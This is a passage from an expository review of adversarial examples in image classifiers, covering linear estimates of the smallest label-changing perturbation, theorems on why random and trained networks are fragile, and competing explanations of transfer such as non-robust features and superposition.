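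They also counted the images whose logit gap was too small for the budget, replacing the gradient gap with the sum of the two logits' gradient norms. That sum is never smaller than the gradient gap, so at the image itself this test is stricter than the original ratio. Training methods that left more images below the threshold tended to have lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack. This supports judging the gap and the slope together, although the test uses gradients only at the original image.

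### Predicted and measured accuracy

Shafahi and colleagues tested the formula by computing ε_L for each test image and predicting that the network would withstand the attack if ε_L was larger than the budget. They then attacked the same networks, once by raising the cross-entropy loss and once by working directly on the logits, as in an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner.

| Network | Budget | Predicted accuracy | Measured, attack on the loss | Measured, attack on the logits |
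|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 0.0% | 13.33% | 10.64% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 8/255 | 54.97% | 56.22% | 55.57% |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.3 | 0.0% | 7.05% | 0.23% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.3 | 56.73% | 95.25% | 95.41% |

For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the formula's predicted accuracy is within 0.6 percentage points of the accuracy measured under the logit-based attack. But both measured accuracies for this network are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for a single gradient-sign step. Twenty steps of PGD cut the accuracy of this network, which Mądry and colleagues trained, to about 46%, or 47% when the attack used the logits. The formula therefore overestimated accuracy under the stronger attack by eight or nine points. A single-step attack relies on the same linear approximation as the formula, so their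 agreement is weak evidence that ε_L is the true smallest perturbation.

With ordinary training, the formula predicts that no image will survive, yet a few do. Some of those may still have adversarial examples closer to the original image, because a single step at the full budget tests only one point and can skip over a nearby region where the label is wrong.

On MNIST, the formula's prediction for the adversarially trained network is 39 points too low. A weak attack does not explain the difference, because the network still scored 93.20% under 40 steps of PGD on the loss. Shafahi and colleagues called the formula a good ballpark approximation on MNIST, but that description is too favorable given an error of this size.

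### Where the linear estimate fails

The MNIST budget of 0.3 is nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 budget, so the formula extrapolates a slope measured at one point over a much longer distance. The formula also assumes that the attacker can move every pixel by ε in either direction, but a pixel at 0 can only increase and one at 1 can only decrease. MNIST images consist almost entirely of such pixels, so many of the changes the formula relies on are impossible.

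Hein and Andriushchenko worked out the correction. Let roomᵢ be the distance from pixel i to its limit in the direction the attacker wants to move it. The smallest change t then satisfies

Σ |dᵢ| · min(t, roomᵢ) = G

In the earlier example, suppose that pixels with no room to move account for half of the gradient gap of 500. The attacker can use only the other 250, so the required change doubles from 0.008 to 0.016. Shafahi and colleagues left this limit out of their formula, which probably explains part of the error on MNIST. Including it should matter less on CIFAR-10, where the budget is small and most colour values can move both ways.

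Curvature can make the estimate too high or too low. In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) proved that the ℓ2 version of the ratio is exact if the logits are linear throughout a ball around the image that reaches the nearest boundary, but they noted that real networks usually violate this condition. The boundary is farther away than the formula predicts if the gap closes more slowly as the image moves, and nearer if it closes faster. For example, a gap of 4 with a gradient gap of 2 gives an estimate of 2, which is more than the pixel range, yet the gap may start to shrink rapidly one pixel level away. The networks that Biggio and colleagues first found hard to evade had nearly flat scores of this kind.

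Etmann and colleagues nevertheless found that the estimate was a good guide to individual images. For 1,000 images on each of two networks, one trained on ImageNet and one on MNIST, they compared the ratio with the distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the prediction. The two were highly correlated on both networks. However, the researchers had trained these networks with a penalty on the loss gradient, which they suspected made the ImageNet networks more linear, so the result may not carry over to networks trained without the penalty.

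Attacks can reduce the error by recomputing the gradients as they go. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) approximated the boundary by a plane at the current point. They found two points on that plane, the one closest to the current point and the one closest to the original image, and stepped to a weighted average of the two. Without the second point, the search usually went farther than necessary. Ngnawé and colleagues used this attack to estimate distances.

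*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), a study of such searches, notes that the smallest perturbation has no closed-form solution and that every successful attack gives an upper bound on it. The ratio ε_L is neither an upper nor a lower bound. To make it a guaranteed lower bound, one would have to replace the gradient gap at the image with the largest gradient gap anywhere nearby.

### What adversarial training does to the logits

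Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training shrank the logit gap on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though it rewards a network for keeping the correct class ahead under attack. The gradient gap shrank much more, so the ratio rose. For instance, if a network's logit gap fell from 4 to 2 while its gradient gap fell from 500 to 50, the estimated smallest perturbation would rise from 0.008 to 0.04, or about ten pixel levels.

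Most of the improvement came from smaller gradients, and a little came from better alignment. The logits also shrank, and they shrank more when training used a stronger attack. This shrinkage was too small to explain the whole decrease in the gap.

Shafahi and colleagues attributed the smaller gaps to the cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes. A simplified case with two classes shows how this works. Suppose a network gets a fraction p of attacked images right and has a gap of the same size m on every image, in favour of the correct class when it is right and the wrong class when it is wrong. The average loss is

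p · ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + (1 − p) · ln(1 + eᵐ)

The average training loss is lowest when the logit gap is m = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the fraction of inputs the network classifies correctly. The best gap is about 4.6 if the network is right 99% of the time, but only 1.4 if it is right 80% of the time. Attacks during training cause more errors, which lowers p and makes the best gap smaller.

These measurements led Shafahi and colleagues to ask whether shrinking the logits directly would also shrink the gradients, without having to generate adversarial examples during training. Both shrink under adversarial training, but this does not establish that one causes the other. The last layer of a network is linear, so training can make every logit ten times smaller by dividing that layer's weights and constants by 10. This would reduce a penalty on large logits, but every adversarial example would still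 work. In their experiments, such penalties raised robust accuracy only when they also added random noise to the training images.

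## Why trained networks are steep around their data

A network can give an image an unremarkable score and still be so steep around that image that a very short step brings the score to zero. Researchers have proved this for networks with random weights and for networks trained by gradient descent on simple artificial data. Most of the theorems concern a network with a single output f(x), whose sign decides between two classes. For an ℓ2 attacker, f(x) corresponds to the logit gap and the Euclidean length of its gradient corresponds to the gradient gap, so the estimated distance to a changed label is |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖.

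### Networks with random weights

In a weighted sum w·x of d inputs, the usual random weights have variance 1/d. If each input has a typical size of 1, the image x has length √d, but w and the score w·x both have a size of about 1. A step of length 1 along w is therefore usually enough, or nearly enough, to flip the score's sign. That step is 1/√d of the image's length, which is 1.8% for 3,072 inputs and 0.26% for 150,528. DeepFool's perturbations for GoogLeNet were about as small, but GoogLeNet's weights are trained, not random, so the match may be a coincidence.

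Daniely and Schacham proved in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that random networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs) have the same weakness, up to logarithmic factors. Moving the image switches some units on or off, which is equivalent to restoring or deleting columns of the weight matrices. A random matrix with many more columns than rows stays far from degenerate after losing a large share of its columns, so the gradient keeps at least a constant length all around the image. The output at the original image is no larger than about √(ln d), so following the gradient for a distance of that order must change the output's sign. The result holds for any distribution of images, including those that some other classifier could label robustly.

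Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) showed in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one gradient step is enough to flip the prediction of a random two-layer network. For smooth activations (the function each unit applies to its weighted sum), the output and the gradient are both about 1 in size, while the second derivatives are only about 1/√d in every direction. The gradient therefore barely changes over a step of length 1, and the network is almost linear along it. ReLUs have no second derivative at zero, so the proof for ReLU networks bounds the change in the gradient directly. Bubeck and colleagues saw their theorems as confirming Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation.

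*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the near-linearity to any fixed depth. The step is still proportional to 1/√d, but the constant in the bound grows exponentially with the number of layers. The paper also proved that some limit on depth is necessary, because a random ReLU network can be so deep that its output is almost constant and has no nearby sign change. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) removed the restrictions on width for fully connected networks.

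Convolutional networks are harder to analyse because they apply the same weights at every position in an image, so they have far fewer independent random weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) gets around this by using rotations. Rotating the list of values at every position has the same effect as rotating the random weights, so positive and negative outputs are both common among the rotated images. In high dimensions, almost every rotation is close to one that gives the opposite sign. However, the relevant dimension is the number of values at one position, and a colour photograph has only three, which is too few for the guarantee to be useful.

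*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, February 2026) reduced the distance to about 1/√N of the image's length, where N is the total number of inputs. Daniely and Mehalel used a Fourier decomposition to split each convolution into small blocks that act separately, which let them bound how much the convolution can stretch a signal. One gradient step then flips the sign with a probability of at least 95%.

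| Result | Type of random network | Condition on width | How to flip the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, fixed depth, ReLU | Each layer much narrower than the last | Follow the gradient |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Fully connected, two layers, smooth or ReLU | Less than exponential in d; with ReLU, also somewhat more than d | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, fixed depth, ReLU | No layer exponentially wider than another | One gradient step |
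| Daniely | Convolutional, fixed depth, ReLU | Only a weak lower limit | No method given |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, fixed depth, smooth | Channels (values per position) cannot increase much between layers | One gradient step |

Real image classifiers usually turn three colour channels into dozens in their first layer, and many use ReLUs, so even the 2026 theorem does not cover them. A more basic limitation is that a random network has not learned any labels, so flipping the sign of its output does not turn a right answer into a wrong one. Training could in principle raise the scores or flatten the slopes enough to remove the weakness.

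A small experiment by Daniely and Schacham suggests that training does not remove nearby adversarial examples. They trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even from odd MNIST digits, scaling each image to have length 28 as a vector. For most of the 1,000 digits they attacked, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether training preserves the near-linearity that their proof relies on.

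### What gradient descent converges to

Work on trained networks starts from a theorem by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li about homogeneous networks. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) restates the theorem and builds on it. A network is homogeneous if multiplying every parameter by the same positive number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. For instance, doubling all the parameters of a two-layer ReLU network with no constant after the last layer makes the output four times as large.

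The theorem assumes gradient descent with infinitely small steps and the two-class form of cross-entropy or a similar loss. Suppose that at some point the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, the parameters θ grow without limit, but their direction converges to a candidate solution of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

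where yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the class. A candidate solution satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be one.

For a linear classifier without a constant, the gradient with respect to the input is θ, so the smallest θ that meets the conditions also puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. But in a network with a hidden layer, small parameters do not guarantee a small gradient.

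Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with d training examples, half in each class, each at distance √d from the origin along its own coordinate axis. One network has a hidden unit for each example xⱼ, with weights 2xⱼ/d and the constant −1. Each unit is on for its own example and well below its threshold for the others, so no perturbation shorter than √d/2 can change a label. Halving these hidden-unit weights and removing the constants gives a second network whose outputs on the training examples are still exactly +1 and −1. The sum of the squared parameters falls from 2d + 4 to d + 1, so the second network is a better solution to the margin problem.

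The network without the constants is also much easier to fool, because every unit is exactly at its threshold on all the other examples. An attacker can raise the d/2 units of the opposite class by 4/d each, a total of 2, which changes the output from +1 to −1. This perturbation is 2√2 long, or about 2.8, for any d. With 3,072 inputs, no perturbation shorter than 27.7 changes the prediction of the network with the constants.

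This comparison does not show which network training will find, but Vardi and colleagues proved that every candidate solution is fragile under three conditions: the training examples are nearly at right angles to one another, both classes are well represented, and the number of examples m is small enough relative to d. A perturbation of length on the order of √(d/m) then flips the prediction on every training example. The same perturbation works for all of them, apart from its sign. The result holds for a hidden layer of any width.

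The limit on m excludes ordinary image datasets, which have more examples than pixels. In experiments with random inputs of 100 to 1,000 dimensions, Vardi and colleagues used up to d¹·⁵ examples, far more than the limit allows. At least 92% of the examples still had outputs within 10% of the smallest margin, and a single small perturbation flipped the predictions for all of these. Widening the hidden layer from 100 to 8,000 units hardly changed the size of the perturbation.

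### The clustered-data example

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to test data and to much larger training sets. Their examples come from k clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. A class can contain several clusters, just as the class of even digits contains 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Each example is a cluster centre plus random noise, and the centres μ₁, …, μₖ have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other.

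Suppose the data has d = 3,072 dimensions and 100 clusters, with exactly perpendicular centres μⱼ and no noise. A robust network can have one hidden unit per cluster, with weights 4μⱼ/d and a constant of −2. At a cluster's centre, its own unit outputs 4 − 2 = 2, and every other unit receives −2 and stays off. The slope is 4/√d, or 0.072, so no perturbation shorter than 2/0.072, or about 28, can change the label.

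A simpler classifier adds up all the centres, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other:

w = (y₁μ₁ + … + yₖμₖ) / d

It also classifies every centre correctly, with a score of +1 or −1. But w has a component along all 100 centres, so its length is √(k/d), or 0.18. The score is half that of the robust network and the slope is two and a half times as steep, so a perturbation of length 1/0.18, or about 5.5, is enough to flip the prediction. In general, the required length is √(d/k), which would be 17.5 with 10 clusters and 1.8 with 1,000.

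Frei and colleagues proved that trained two-layer ReLU networks, though nonlinear, have the same weakness as the simpler linear classifier. In any candidate solution of the margin problem, each hidden unit's weights are a weighted sum of training examples. Because the clusters are nearly perpendicular, the network must give every cluster a comparable total weight to fit them all. This makes the output sensitive to all k cluster directions. A perturbation of order √(d/k) therefore flips the prediction on nearly every test example, although the network classifies nearly all clean ones correctly. With noise included, a robust network of the same kind can still withstand perturbations of up to √d/8.

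This theorem applies in very high dimensions, and its constants keep it from applying to real images. If the noise in each input has a standard deviation of 1, the largest the theorem allows, its conditions rule out even two clusters at both 3,072 and 150,528 dimensions. With a standard deviation of 1/√d, they allow nine clusters at 3,072 dimensions. The theorem also covers only two-layer networks and two classes. It does establish that gradient descent can miss a robust solution that the same architecture could represent, and that widening the network does not solve the problem.

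### Changing the activation or the labels

Min and Vidal (2024) argue in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* that the fragility depends on the activation. If training starts from very small weights, each hidden unit first turns towards a weighted average of the examples that switch it on. With ReLUs, those examples all count equally, so the unit turns towards the average of a whole class. Min and Vidal multiplied the ReLU's output by the cosine of the angle between the unit's weights and the input, raised to the power p − 1. When p is 3 or more, the examples closest to the unit's direction dominate, and the unit tends to settle on a single cluster.

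Min and Vidal scaled the cluster centres to length 1 and proved that, with k clusters, an input change of length about 1/√k can make a classifier built from class averages fail. That length is 0.1 for 100 clusters. For a classifier built from individual clusters, it is about 0.71 for any number of clusters. Min and Vidal constructed both classifiers by hand and conjectured that gradient descent finds them. Simulations with 10 clusters in 1,000 dimensions agreed with the conjecture.

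They also trained networks to tell even from odd MNIST digits. Robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack rose with p, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than with ReLUs. But the hidden units did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement.

More detailed labels can have a similar effect. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* the ReLU half of Min and Vidal's conjecture for networks whose second layer stays fixed during training. They also proved that a similar network learns each cluster's direction separately when it is trained to predict the cluster rather than just the class. Adding up its cluster probabilities by class gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of order √d. The proofs require d to be at least of order k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters, so ten clusters would require roughly ten billion input dimensions.

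Li and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by merging its ten classes into two groups of five. A standard image network trained on all ten labels was more robust at telling the two groups apart than one trained only on the group labels. But ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers already train on all ten labels and are still easy to fool. A class such as "dog" may contain clusters that the labels do not separate, though it is unclear whether these would be nearly perpendicular, as the theorems require.

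### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Even an ideal training method could not make a network smooth if the network had too few parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L of any function with p parameters that fits n noisy training examples too closely. For inputs scaled to a length of about 1, and leaving out logarithmic factors and the effect of the noise level,

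L ≥ √(nd/p)

The bound has three conditions:

- The labels contain some randomness that the inputs cannot predict, and the function's training error is below that noise level, so it has memorised part of the noise.
- The function changes smoothly with its parameters, and none of the parameters is enormous.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant has almost the same value on nearly all of them. Gaussian inputs and points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy this, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.

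The proof can be sketched for labels that are randomly +1 or −1. By isoperimetry, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L cannot be near +1 on a large share of inputs and near −1 on another large share, so at least one of the two values has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). Both labels occur often among the n examples, so the chance that the function fits them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p.

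When p equals n, roughly the minimum number of parameters needed to fit the data, the bound on L is √d. The output can then change by 1 over a step of 1/√d, the same scale as in random networks. Making the bound independent of d takes about nd parameters, or 154 million for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

Bubeck and Sellke expected real images to behave as if they had far fewer dimensions than pixels. Assuming 15 to 150 effective dimensions for MNIST, they estimated that a robust network would need 1 to 10 million parameters. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST networks had become robust at between 200,000 and 3 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gave an estimate of 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained ImageNet networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke called this comparison highly speculative. It relies on guesses about the dimension and the noise,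 and it applies a result about ℓ2 distances and training error to ℓ∞ attacks on test images.

Other researchers have since studied these conditions. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) studies networks whose weights can be arbitrarily large, a case Bubeck and Sellke left open. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) examines why the proof needs isoperimetry and notes that this condition improves on a standard probability bound only when L is below about √d.

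The bound applies to the steepest point anywhere in the input space, which may be far from any real image. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data and still have a tiny average slope, so the bound does not prove that a network is steep around a typical photograph. Extra parameters also do not make a network smooth by themselves, since Frei and colleagues' trained networks are fragile at any width. The bound does not apply if training stops before the network starts to memorise noise, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which stopping early improved robustness.

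## What adversarial perturbations exploit, and why they transfer

A perturbation computed for one network often fools others, including those with a different architecture or different training images. Researchers call this transfer, and black-box attacks that use a substitute network depend on it. For transfer to occur, separately trained networks must be sensitive to many of the same directions. Steepness alone does not explain this, because two networks could be equally steep in unrelated directions. Researchers disagree about what the shared directions represent.

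### Agreement on the wrong class

Goodfellow and colleagues found that different classifiers often make the same mistake on an adversarial example. They attacked a deep maxout network on MNIST and gave the altered digits to two simpler models, a shallow softmax model, which is linear, and a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network. An RBF network gives a class a high score only when the input is close to a stored centre.

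The softmax model assigned the same wrong class as the maxout network to 54.6% of the examples the maxout network misclassified, and the RBF network did so for 16.0%. These figures partly reflect the two models' different error rates. When counting only the examples that a model and the maxout network both misclassified, the softmax model agreed with the maxout network's class 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network 54.3%.

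If two classifiers both misread a digit and each picked one of the nine wrong digits at random, they would agree about 11% of the time. That baseline is probably too low, because classifiers may tend towards the same wrong digits. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a maxout network, 45.3% of its confident detections were 5s and none were 8s.

Goodfellow and colleagues extended their linear account to explain why different networks make the same mistakes. If every network roughly resembles the linear classifier that the same data would produce, their weights are similar, and a perturbation that matches the signs of one network's weights largely matches those of the others. They noted that this does not explain every shared mistake. It also does not explain what the similar weights respond to.

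### Fragile patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the shared weights respond to real patterns in the data. Some of these patterns predict an image's label well but are invisible to people, and a small perturbation can reverse them. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses these patterns as readily as ears or tails. Two networks trained on similar images learn many of the same patterns, so a perturbation that reverses them fools both.

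In their definition, a feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the usefulness of f is the average of y·f(x). Its robust usefulness is the average of the lowest y·f(x + δ) an attacker can reach within the budget. A useful but non-robust feature has positive usefulness and negative robust usefulness.

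For example, suppose one robust feature has a usefulness of 0.8, which an attack can lower only to 0.7, and ten fragile features each have a usefulness of 0.3, which the attack can lower to −0.2. A classifier that adds up all eleven gives the correct class an average score of 0.8 + 3.0 = 3.8 on clean images. Under attack, the average falls to 0.7 − 2.0 = −1.3, and the typical prediction flips. With only the robust feature, the average score would stay positive under attack, at 0.7, but it would be only 0.8 on clean images.

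### The relabelling experiment

To test whether perturbations contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only the perturbations could teach a network the true classes:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the original images.
2. They picked a target class for every training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that pairs each class with another, such as "dog" with "horse".
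3. They perturbed each image slightly until the classifier assigned it to the target class. On CIFAR-10 the ℓ2 budget was 0.5.
4. They replaced the true label with the target class, so that to a person the images looked mislabelled.
5. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered test images with their true labels.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet (a few broad classes) |
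|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random targets, the visible content of an image carries almost no information about its new label. The fixed rule makes the test harder, because every training image that shows a dog is labeled "horse". A network that learned from visible content would call the dogs in the test set horses and score close to zero. An accuracy of 43.7% means that the network often followed the pattern in the perturbation instead, and that this pattern also occurs in unaltered images of horses.

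Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They took an adversarially trained network and, for each training image, altered an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations as the training image in the network's second-to-last layer. The new images kept mainly the features that the robust network used. A new network trained normally on these images had good clean accuracy and considerable robustness. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the source, the newly trained network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

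To connect these patterns with transfer, they trained five architectures on the fixed-target images perturbed using a ResNet-50. The architectures that scored higher on the clean test set after this training were fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained normally. Shared patterns would produce this trend, though five architectures is a small sample.

### Replies and counterexamples

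The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, argued that the perturbations might also add faint traces of robust features from the target class. He found that such traces could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy with random targets. This weakens the random-target result but does not overturn it. Leakage is less likely to explain the fixed-target result, because the faint traces would have to outweigh plainly visible features that point to another class.

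Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also find perturbations that contain no useful pattern. His attack on a CIFAR-10 network lowered both that network's loss for the target class and ten other networks' loss for the true class. The resulting perturbations fooled the network under attack but almost never fooled a newly trained one. He then repeated the fixed-target experiment with these perturbations.

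| Attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | Success on the attacked network | Success on a new network | Accuracy on true labels after relabelled training | Agreement with the shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The last column gives the share of clean test images that the retrained network labelled according to the fixed rule, for example by calling a dog a horse. When trained on Nakkiran's perturbations, the network learned from the images' visible content and almost nothing else. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had not claimed all adversarial examples come from useful patterns. They also pointed out that finding perturbations that neither transfer nor help a new network learn strengthens the evidence for a link between transfer and shared patterns.

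The PGD row complicates another part of the reply from Ilyas and colleagues, who reported that their networks followed the perturbations more than the visible content. In Nakkiran's ℓ∞ test, the network followed the visible content more, by 40.4% to 23.7%. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, it followed the perturbations more, by 33.2% to 27.3%. Networks can learn the patterns in each case, but how strongly they rely on them depends on the attack and the budget.

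Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. Its images are all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1, slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, but when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images to 99.9% training accuracy, a change of 0.01 flipped almost every test prediction. The network was robust after one pass through the data and became fragile as it fitted the wrong labels. Overfitting was enough to make it fragile, as in Tanay and Griffin's similar black-and-white problem.

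Nakkiran also called the definition of non-robust features vacuous, because for any robust feature it is possible to construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged a related problem, which they credited to Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). Adding a useless, easily altered feature to a robust one gives a sum that is useful and non-robust. But an attack on that sum would change only the useless part, and a network trained on the relabelled images would then fail on clean ones. The relabelling experiment is therefore better evidence for fragile patterns than the formal definition is.

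Ilyas and colleagues used one label-trained classifier to extract the patterns that adversarial perturbations exploit and another to test them, so their experiment shows only that the patterns are useful for that kind of training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises the question of whether they are useful more widely.

### Features that share dimensions

Another explanation starts from how a network stores what it has learned. Researchers who study the insides of networks use "feature" for a property, such as fur or wheels, that a layer represents as a direction in the space of its activations. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles. If it represents 100 features, their directions must overlap, an arrangement called superposition. The reading for feature j is then

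aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

where aᵢ is the activation of feature i and vᵢ is its direction, with length 1. The sum is interference from the other features. On ordinary inputs most features are inactive, so the interference stays small.

An attacker can activate many features slightly at once. Suppose a feature overlaps each of the 99 others by 0.2, positively or negatively, which is roughly the typical overlap when 100 directions spread evenly through 20 dimensions. Suppose also that the attacker can change each activation by 0.05. If the directions were perpendicular, the feature's reading would shift by only 0.05. With the overlaps, an attacker who gives each change the same sign as its overlap can shift the reading by 0.05 × (1 + 99 × 0.2), or about 1.04. The calculation is the same as in the linear explanation, with overlaps in place of pixel weights.

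*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested the idea on small networks that squeeze a list of features through a narrow layer and reconstruct it. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The paper makes only tentative claims about how much superposition matters in practice, but it suggests a reason adversarial examples transfer. If the features that occur together in the data determine how a network arranges its directions, networks trained on similar data will have similar overlaps.

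Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this cause directly in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each artificial input contained separate evidence for several classes, and the correct class was the one with the most evidence. A linear network had to pass the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. They varied how evidence for different classes occurred together, trained networks from different random starting points, and measured how often an attack on one network fooled another.

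- With independent evidence, the networks arranged their classes differently and 5% of attacks transferred.
- When evidence for classes occurred in pairs, 33% transferred.
- When the classes formed a ring and neighbours tended to occur together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

Compression also affected robustness. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example that left the true class unchanged. With only two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. Stevinson and colleagues also found that PGD perturbations closely matched the direction their theory predicted, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weaker evidence, because the predicted direction is the gradient of the logit gap, which PGD would follow in any linear network.

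### Tests of superposition in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the logits. In these networks, each class has a weight vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the narrow layer's output. For each successful attack, they compared the effect on classes not directly involved with the effect predicted from the overlaps between class vectors.

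| Dimensions before the logits | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Correlation of predicted and actual effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

Overlaps between class vectors shape the attacks when the layer is narrow. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap from 0.61 to 0.12 but hardly improved robust accuracy. The attack flipped about 80% of correct predictions in the narrowest networks and 85% in the widest. This overlap is therefore not the main reason these networks are fragile, though features in earlier layers may still interfere. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

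Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the stronger claim that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In small reconstruction networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, increasing superposition made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. Because they could not change superposition directly in a real network, they used sparse autoencoders to study ImageNet classifiers with different amounts of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary.

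The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust classifiers more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition, though reconstruction error is only an indirect measure of it. In the last group of layers, clean images activated 126 dictionary features on average, single-step adversarial examples 128, and PGD examples 351. The increase under PGD would be expected if attacks work by activating many features at once, but the single-step attack barely changed the count.

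Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) that adversarial training can also increase superposition. They estimated the number of effective features from how evenly a sparse autoencoder's total activation was spread over its dictionary. Adversarial training up to doubled this number on two-class problems but cut it by up to 60% on ten-class problems. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in deep ones.

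Bereska and colleagues concluded that robust training adds features when a network has spare capacity and removes them when it does not. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet's thousand classes may have little spare capacity, which would reconcile their results with Gorton and Lewis's. But a network can become more robust while its superposition increases, so superposition cannot be the only cause of adversarial vulnerability.

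Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect superposition with fragile patterns. He gave a small reconstruction network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones that stood in for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels he tested. The design made this outcome likely because the attack was large enough to erase or fake any weak feature. The weak features never exceeded 0.2, while the attack's budget, set at 10% of the average input length, was about 1.

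### Where the accounts meet and where they differ

The linear account describes how small changes add up, and it is compatible with the other two. Fragile patterns in the data can determine which weights a network learns, and superposition can determine which other features those weights disturb. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could also explain the relabelling experiment, with networks learning the true classes from the perturbations because these activate mixtures of useful features.

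The accounts differ on what would make a network robust. If fragile patterns are the cause, removing them from the training images should improve robustness even with the same architecture and training method, and Ilyas and colleagues found that it did. If superposition is the cause, a network with room for every feature should be robust even when trained on the original images. The experiment with wider vision transformers did not support this prediction, although it widened only one layer.

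The two accounts also differ on transfer. If attacks exploit fragile patterns, they should transfer between any networks that learn those patterns. Under superposition, an attack on one network could fail on another that learned the same features but arranged them differently, as happened with independent evidence in the artificial task. Nakkiran's perturbations fool one network and almost no others, which is a problem for any account that treats transfer as automatic.

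### What this means for bounding the logits

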